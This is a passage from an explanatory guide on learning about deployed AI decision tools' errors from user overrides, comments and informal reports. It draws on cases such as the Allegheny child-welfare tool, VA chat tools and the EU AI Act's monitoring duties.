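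To find out which change occurred, reviewers judge all 63 overridden outputs and a random 100 of the 437 that staff followed, in mixed order and without knowing what the user decided. They find that 50 of the overrides were corrective and that 11 of the 100 followed outputs were wrong. At that rate, about 48 of the 437 followed outputs were wrong, so the model made about 98 errors in 500 cases and was right about 80% of the time. Users caught about half of the errors and rejected about 3% of the right outputs, as they usually do, so the model has become worse and the users have not changed.

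With a sample of 100, the model's accuracy that week could have been from about 74% to 85%, but even the top of that range is below the usual 90%. If the reviewers had looked only at the overrides, they would have seen 50 good decisions out of 63 and missed the 48 or so errors that staff had followed.

### Whose doubts go unrecorded

The alarm worked in this example because users caught half of the model's errors. On a ward where users catch only a tenth, the same fall in accuracy would barely change the number of overrides. Suppose staff there also override 40 outputs in a usual week, of which five are wrong and 35 are right. If the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, its errors double from 50 to 100, but overrides rise only to 41. The more users over-rely on a model, the less a deployer can learn about its errors from their overrides. The deployer therefore needs to review outputs that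 users followed regularly, even when no alarm has gone off.

An override does not prove that there was an error, as Poly and colleagues' review of drug alerts showed. A provider can use an override log to see where users disagreed with its model, but someone still has to establish who was right.

Comments and ratings are also biased because some people are more likely to give them. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to rate answers, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, at 0.17 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Frequent users also seemed to write more comments, but that association was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

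Survey respondents who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, comment on their own use or report technical problems. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives, which suggests that feedback tends to leave them out. Among the 78 respondents who had used none of ChatGPT's feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them. The survey can't be used to estimate how common feedback is, because the researchers recruited partly on AI forums and screened other participants to find people who had given feedback.

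In a hospital, a few enthusiasts might write most of the comments and agency nurses on night shifts none. If a ward sends no comments, the model could be working well there, or staff could be too busy to comment or not know how. Asking a small random sample of users for comments every month would reach people who don't volunteer them, and recording who replies would show which groups are still missing.

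### Training the model on its users' decisions

Feeding overrides back into the model as training data can teach it wrong answers, because some overrides are mistakes. Suppose the provider treats each final decision as the correct answer. In the usual week of the alarm example, 460 of 500 answers would be right, or 92%, slightly better than the model's own 90%. On the ward where users catch only a tenth of the errors, 420 would be right, or 84%. A new version trained on that ward's decisions would learn from less accurate answers than the old version gave.

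The kind of error matters as much as the number. On the over-reliant ward, staff followed 45 wrong outputs in a usual week, and the model's feedback would count each one as a confirmed success. If users also override more often for one group of people, the model can learn the same pattern. Kentucky's judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants, and a model trained on their decisions could learn to give black defendants higher scores, which the judges would no longer need to override.

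*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* mentions software that learns how each prescriber responds to alerts and suppresses some of them on that basis. So far, single-site studies have shown that this is feasible. It could spare a doctor many useless warnings. But a doctor who habitually dismisses correct alerts would also see fewer of them, and no one could discover the mistake from override records, because suppressed alerts can't be overridden.

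A safer approach is to retrain only on cases whose answers come from later outcomes or from reviewers who did not see the model's output. These cases should include a random sample of those where users followed the output. Before releasing the new version, the provider should test it on a separate set of reviewed cases, split by patient group. It is unclear how much bias retraining on overrides adds in practice, because the calculation above depends entirely on how well users override.

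### A fall from 87.64% to 33.29%

A falling override rate is not an improvement in itself, though deployers may also be tempted to treat it as one. Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report that their framework reduced overrides of AI diagnoses from 87.64% to 33.29%. No doctor in the study accepted or overrode a diagnosis, so this drop is not evidence that doctors came to accept most of them.

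The researchers used a language model, Qwen 2.5, to produce diagnoses for 6,689 cardiovascular cases from an American hospital's records of 2001 to 2012. A formula then gave each diagnosis a score:

score = w₁ × confidence + w₂ × similarity + w₃ × length.

Confidence is the model's own rating of its certainty. Similarity measures how close the diagnosis is in meaning to the one in the patient's record. Length scores favour diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters. If the overall score fell below a threshold, the researchers counted the diagnosis as overridden. The weights and the threshold depended on the model's rating of how clear its explanation was.

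For diagnoses with the clearest explanations, the weights were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the threshold was 0.55. Take a diagnosis with full confidence, a suitable length and a similarity of only 0.1, the minimum in the formula. Its score is

0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.73,

so it counts as accepted even though it barely resembles the recorded diagnosis. A confident, well-phrased mistake could pass easily.

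The fall in overrides came from repeated adjustments to the settings. A low enough threshold would have reduced overrides to zero without improving any diagnosis. Yu and colleagues gave wrong acceptances more weight than overrides when they tuned the thresholds, but they do not report how many wrong diagnoses the final formula accepted or how many right ones it rejected. They also found that the formula overrode 99.3% of low-confidence diagnoses and 1.7% of high-confidence ones. That difference is largely built into the formula, because confidence is part of the score.

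The study therefore shows only that the formula accepted more of the model's diagnoses after tuning, not that decisions improved or that doctors and AI agreed more. A doctor could not use the formula for a new patient, since it needs the recorded diagnosis for comparison. Yu and colleagues plan to compare the formula's overrides with those of physicians in real time, but that comparison would still need to count right and wrong outputs separately.

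### Duties to monitor and report

In the European Union, the AI Act makes parts of this process legal duties for high-risk systems. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to pass relevant information to the provider. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. They must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider. One week above an alarm limit would not be a serious incident, but a review that found dangerous errors could be a reason to suspend the system.

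Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if someone has died. *The EU AI Act* lists incident reporting under Article 72, but the duty is in Article 73. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because the rules on medical devices already require reports of other serious incidents.

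These duties start on the postponed dates for high-risk systems, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 depending on the type. Deployers will also have to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for deployers that want to compare a model's behaviour across a whole year.

Measure 3.3 of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for organisations to let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes, and to include this feedback in their evaluation of the system. The suggested actions reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-3.3* include measuring how well error reporting works, how many people take part and how many know they can. A deployer that followed these suggestions would notice if only its most enthusiastic users were commenting.

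The Joint Commission, which accredits many American healthcare organisations, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals monitor the quality of AI tools after introducing them and report safety events confidentially, so that other hospitals can learn from these events. A hospital that shares such a report should include the model's version and the number of outputs its staff saw, because without these details another hospital cannot tell whether the same fault affects its own patients.

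## How to learn from users when there is no formal channel

Users notice errors even when they have no formal channel for reporting them. They may tell a colleague or supervisor, open a help-desk ticket, file a report in a general incident system, work around the problem, or quietly stop using the tool. A deployer that knows where to look can recover some of this knowledge later.

### Where users take problems

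In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2026) asked Swiss physicians about risks to patients from electronic medical records (EMR). Of these physicians, 398 had experienced an incident in the previous four weeks. They could give more than one answer about where they had raised it.

| Whom the physicians told | Share of the 398 |
|---|---|
| Colleagues | 41.0% |
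| Supervisors | 34.7% |
| Incident reporting system | 32.2% |
| IT department or vendor | 25.6% |
| Nobody | 17.6% |

About half (49.7%) used neither the incident system nor IT. After subtracting those who told nobody, about 32% told only colleagues or supervisors. Fewer than one in ten of the invited physicians completed the survey. It covered record systems in general rather than AI, although a quarter of the incidents involved ordering, alerts or decision support. The reports that staff file can also be hard to find later. Schwappach and colleagues point out that staff may file a mistake caused by a confusing screen as a medication error, because the medication error is the part they can see.

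*Designing AI Feedback Systems by Industry* (Benzing, 2026) reports on Microsoft's July 2025 survey of 1,800 employees. Informal conversation and team meetings were the most common ways to give feedback on AI in nearly every industry. About a third of employees, and closer to half in healthcare, lacked adequate opportunities to give it. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells both AI assistants and employee-survey software, but its findings agree with the Swiss survey on how much people rely on talk.

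Workarounds and quiet abandonment are harder to detect. The Polish counsellors who ticked a false answer for a homeless client created a record that looked like any other. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) studied child-welfare staff who were legally required to run a screening tool. The staff considered it peripheral to planning most cases, but a usage log would have shown only that they ran it.

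Reporting directly to the developer may not work either. Drivers of semi-autonomous cars in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) had specific suggestions for the software but no way to send them to the manufacturer. Reports of flaws in AI models tend to disappear into a developer's inbox or become public complaints on social media, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). It describes a proposal by researchers for a standard report form and a centre that would alert other developers whose systems may have the same flaw.

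### What call workers worked out for themselves

The most detailed study of users with no formal channel is *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), set in Allegheny County, where De-Arteaga and colleagues had already found that child-welfare call workers caught some of their risk tool's wrong scores. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call workers and four supervisors, and watched them use the tool for 21 recommendations or decisions.

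The workers remembered brief training, years earlier, on how to run the tool and view the score. Few recalled anyone telling them which facts the score depended on or how much each counted. The county had published much of this online but told its staff little, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers who understood it would enter data to get the score they wanted.

So the workers investigated the tool on their own. They guessed a family's score before running it, discussed surprising scores across the open office, and ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person changed the result. Their theories were often right, but not always.

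| What workers believed | How the model worked |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports about a family raise the score | Correct |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people in a report raise the score | Correct for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but more children lowered it |
| Contact with public services raises the score | Partly correct, but the model had not used welfare records since November 2018 |
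| The allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | Wrong, since the type of allegation had counted since 2018 |

One worker told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then reran a case with new allegations and saw the score rise. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 between runs with no apparent change in the inputs. The cause could have been a fault or a routine update to the family's records, and only someone with access to the system could have found out which. Surprises like this led some workers to distrust the tool.

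Workers also knew facts about families that the software had no place for, though it did let them choose a broad type of allegation. In one case, the score seemed to be high because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, parents in a dispute had repeatedly reported each other, and each report could raise the score.

The county required anyone who overrode a mandatory investigation to write a reason, which the designers intended partly as a way to report doubtful scores. Workers said they rarely received a useful reply, and that some replies only explained why the score was right. Some workers gave up. As far as the workers could tell, the text box was not a formal feedback channel, because they didn't know of anyone who had to review their comments and could act on them.

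Some workers also believed the analytics team, which discussed override rates at monthly meetings, would accuse them of not using the tool if they overrode it too often. They sometimes agreed with scores they thought were wrong. Workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than before, and they discussed its faults with each other less often. A manager who saw only that objections were falling could have concluded that the tool had improved.

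The workers mostly wanted information. They asked which databases the tool used, and which factors and relatives had raised a particular score. Several wanted to change an input and see the effect, which they were already doing by hand. One suggested showing the three largest influences on each score. Some also wanted reasons they could give to the caseworkers who would have to investigate.

The study covered thirteen people in one office, so it cannot show how common such experiences are, and it describes the county's replies only through the workers' accounts. Kawakami and colleagues did not measure whether the workers' theories led to better overrides. Still, the county could have corrected several of the mistaken beliefs in the table by sharing a list of inputs that it already had.

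### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had plenty of user discussion but no process for learning about safety from it. Its Veterans Health Administration lets staff enter patient information into two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The department's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, considered the risk serious enough to publish a memorandum in January 2026, before finishing its review.

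VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. It concluded that VHA therefore could not have a feedback loop or detect patterns. The officials who introduced the tools had not coordinated with VHA's National Center for Patient Safety.

VA OIG published its final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, in June 2026. Inspectors searched VHA's general incident system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. The patient safety centre's AI lead explained that a manager might file a report according to what happened to the patient and leave out the chat tool. The centre had asked in 2025 to add AI to the system's list of causes, but there had been no formal decision. No one could search patient records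 for AI-written text either, because it wasn't marked.

An internal Microsoft Teams site called "VA GPT feedback & discussion" had 10,997 active users and 1,303 posts and replies in 90 days. The inspectors cited these figures to show how popular the tools were, but did not report whether any posts described safety problems. One person spending a minute on each post or reply could have read them all in about 22 hours.

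Staff had also shared 135 prompts through an app on the site. Of the 79 clinical prompts, 73 were for notes or summaries, so most of this use was paperwork rather than decision support in the strict sense. A wrong summary can still mislead the next doctor. The inspectors identified this as a risk but did not identify any patient the tools had harmed.

VA leaders had compared the tools to search engines and stressed individual users' responsibility. After the January memorandum, they gave the patient safety centre a seat on an AI subcommittee. The centre planned to add an AI category to the incident system and to teach staff to report AI-related events. In May, the Under Secretary for Health agreed to two of the inspectors' three recommendations, including the one on monitoring and reporting, and agreed in principle to the third, on defining permissible uses. The target date for all three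 is April 2027, about 15 months after the memorandum.

### What silence is worth

If nobody reports an error, there may have been none, or users may have kept quiet. Suppose each error that a user notices has a 5% chance of leading to a report, independently of the others. The chance that 20 noticed errors lead to no report is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36,

or 36%.

| Chance that a user reports a noticed error | Chance of no report after 20 noticed errors | Noticed errors needed before silence is less than 5% likely |
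|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 25% | 0.3% | 11 |

Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that users noticed no errors last month or 20. If users report 5% of the errors they notice, a month without reports raises the probability that they noticed none only from 50% to 74%. If they report 25%, it rises to 99.7%. Making reporting easier therefore also makes a month without reports stronger evidence that users noticed no errors. But the manager still learns little about errors that nobody noticed. If users notice one error in ten, 20 noticed errors imply about 200 in all.

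The calculation unrealistically assumes that all users are equally willing to report. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined comments on software that drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients in a large American hospital system. Only 55 of 470 physicians wrote any comments, and those comments covered 467 of 50,123 encounters. The researchers warn that physicians may correct an error without reporting it.

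If one person in ten reports half of the errors they notice and the others report none, the average is still 5%. On a ward where ten people each notice two errors, however, the chance of silence rises from 36% to

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5²)¹⁰ = 0.46,

or 46%, because the ward may have no one who reports.

### Collecting what users already know

The people responsible for a tool can gather informal evidence before they build a formal feedback channel. The times below are rough estimates for one tool in one hospital.

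| Step | What it yields | What it costs | What or whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search help-desk tickets and incident reports | Dated descriptions of particular faults | A day or two of an analyst's time | People who never file reports, and reports that don't name the tool |
| Interview users on every shift | Workarounds, theories about the tool, reasons for not reporting | About half an hour per person, plus cover for their work | Absent or temporary staff, and people who distrust the interviewer |
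| Review sampled cases | An error rate, including errors nobody noticed | About 17 hours of expert time for 100 cases | Rare errors, and cases where the truth is unknown |
| Keep a shared error log | Faults that recur on different wards | A few minutes per entry, and someone to maintain it | Staff without time, or who fear what colleagues will think |
| Name one person to receive reports | A known destination for problems | Protected hours each week, and a deputy | Staff who don't know or trust that person |
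| Record each decision | A history of what changed and why | A few minutes per issue | Anyone whose problem never reached the group |

A search for user feedback should include the tool's official name, its nicknames and misspellings, and words such as "score" and "alert". It should also include tools that staff found for themselves, because consumer tools let people bypass the usual purchasing process. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) describes a survey in which 71% of frontline public workers used generative AI.

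As the VA's search showed, people often don't mention the tool in their reports. The group should therefore read a random sample of the reports that the search did not find, from units where the tool runs. If two of 50 such reports involve the tool and there are 1,000 in all, the search missed about 40, though with so small a sample the real number could be anywhere from about 5 to 140.

In interviews, asking users about the last time they disagreed with the tool is likely to produce more detail than asking whether they trust it. The interviewer should not be the user's manager, and should talk to night staff and people who have stopped using the tool. Watching people work can also show where their accounts are wrong. One Allegheny worker said the score had never changed their recommendation, then changed one after seeing a high score.

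The sample has to include outputs that users followed, for the same reasons that apply to override logs. Even if a sample of 100 outputs contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

**Logging.** *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes reviews of AI failures modelled on the meetings at which hospital doctors discuss cases that went wrong. Staff would record the AI's output, the output they expected, what they did, what happened or could have happened to the patient, and how they noticed the problem. Someone should also preserve the prompt or input, the tool's version and any system logs. Clinicians would start the review and describe the case but leave the technical investigation to others. A shared log should leave out patients' names and link to the protected record instead.

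**Naming a recipient.** Whoever receives user feedback needs time to handle it. According to *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, the people who handle incident reports are often unit managers with several other duties, and some compile statistics by hand because the software is slow or lacks the features they need.

**Recording decisions.** *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how the team behind Hyperscribe, an AI tool built into a medical record system, linked about 107 user comments from roughly three months to investigation records. Each investigation received an outcome, such as a repair, a question to the clinician, an explanation that the system was working as designed, or a longer inquiry. One longer inquiry concerned one patient's data contaminating another's. A deployer should also record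 decisions to change nothing, with the reason, so that the next person to report the same problem gets an answer.

### How far to trust informal reports

Anecdotes overrepresent vivid cases and the views of confident staff. In Dai and colleagues' data, one physician wrote 151 of the 467 comments. Sleep medicine was the second most common subject of safety-related comments, apparently because one sleep specialist commented so often. A manager who ranked problems by the number of comments could have mistaken one doctor's frequent comments for evidence of a widespread fault.

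Counting the people and wards that report a problem, rather than the comments they send, and asking quiet users directly both reduce this bias. A single well-documented case can prove that a fault exists, but finding out how common it is requires checking a sample.

Informal reports also cannot give an error rate, because they do not include the total number of outputs. *From model failure to system harm* notes that even official counts of AI incidents lack reliable figures for exposure and often cannot separate the AI's contribution from other causes. The tool's logs can usually supply the number of outputs, and reviewing a sample of them can help estimate the error rate.

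Where logs are missing, the overlap between two sources gives a rough idea of how many faults remain unknown. Suppose tickets reveal 12 distinct faults and interviews reveal 15, with six in both. The interviews found half of the faults that were in the tickets. If they also found half of all the faults, the total is

12 × 15 / 6 = 30.

The two sources together revealed 21 faults, so about nine remain undiscovered. This is probably an underestimate, because both sources are likely to include the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones.

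Fear of blame is harder to deal with. *AI-Based Patient Safety Incident Reporting System for Nurses (SAFE-Nurse)* attributes under-reporting by nurses to workload, limited feedback and a culture of blame. *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, similarly treats incident reports as partly shaped by how each person weighs the risk to themselves. AI users may also fear admitting that they followed a wrong output or broke the rules for using a tool. VHA's plan to set penalties for inappropriate use could discourage such reports, even if the penalties are otherwise sensible.

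A deployer can let people report anonymously, send the reports to someone outside their line of management, and promise in writing not to use reports or override counts in performance reviews. It can still discipline someone for recklessness based on other evidence. Anonymous reports are harder to investigate, so a contact person who knows the reporter's name but keeps it confidential may work better. No trial seems to have tested whether such measures bring in more reports of AI errors. In Allegheny, a written promise would have meant little if the monthly discussions of override rates had continued.

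### The smallest adequate channel

In June 2026, Oregon's state government issued *User Feedback*, two pages of guidance for AI systems that it builds or configures. The guidance recommends thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons after the output. Users who click thumbs-down are asked to choose a category (wrong, incomplete, unsafe, unclear or other) and can add a description, screenshots or files, and an email address.

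The system's owner or a delegate regularly reviews the feedback and rates problems by severity. Before use continues, the owner should be able to promise that a person will read any report of a wrong or misleading output, and that the system will change if a problem recurs. For higher-risk uses, people must also be able to escalate a problem to a person who will review it and respond. Oregon is still developing further requirements for these uses.

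Buttons like these can collect a fair amount of feedback. Clinicians in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) rated 19,493 of 155,450 responses (12.5%) and gave 1,069 of them a thumbs-down. About 13% of ratings were negative in the first two weeks, while developers were still adjusting the tool, compared with 4% to 7% in later weeks. A change of that size can serve as an early warning, but it cannot show how many of the 135,957 unrated responses were wrong.

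For decision support in a hospital or welfare office, Oregon's form needs a few additions:

- A link outside the tool's output, because a button that appears with an alert can't collect reports of missing alerts.
- Automatic capture of the case, the time, the output and the model version, so that users don't have to type them.
- A named recipient and a deputy, who can suspend the tool or immediately reach someone who can.
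- A reply to every user who leaves contact details, within a fixed time.
- A contract that obliges the provider to answer, since developers are not necessarily bound to act on users' reports, as *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out.

In ward A, the invented ward with 135 sepsis alerts per 1,000 patients, a 12.5% response rate would produce about 17 ratings. Even if all were negative and each took five minutes, the recipient could review them in less than an hour and a half. Investigating a serious fault would take much longer, and the legal duties to report serious incidents would still apply.

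Staff also have to know that the channel exists. In the multi-country survey of public workers, frontline staff used generative AI more than their colleagues but were less aware of the guidelines on it, so an intranet page is not enough. Trainers can have every new user send a practice report during the first course. The deployer can occasionally send its own test reports, including at night, and measure how long a person takes to reply.
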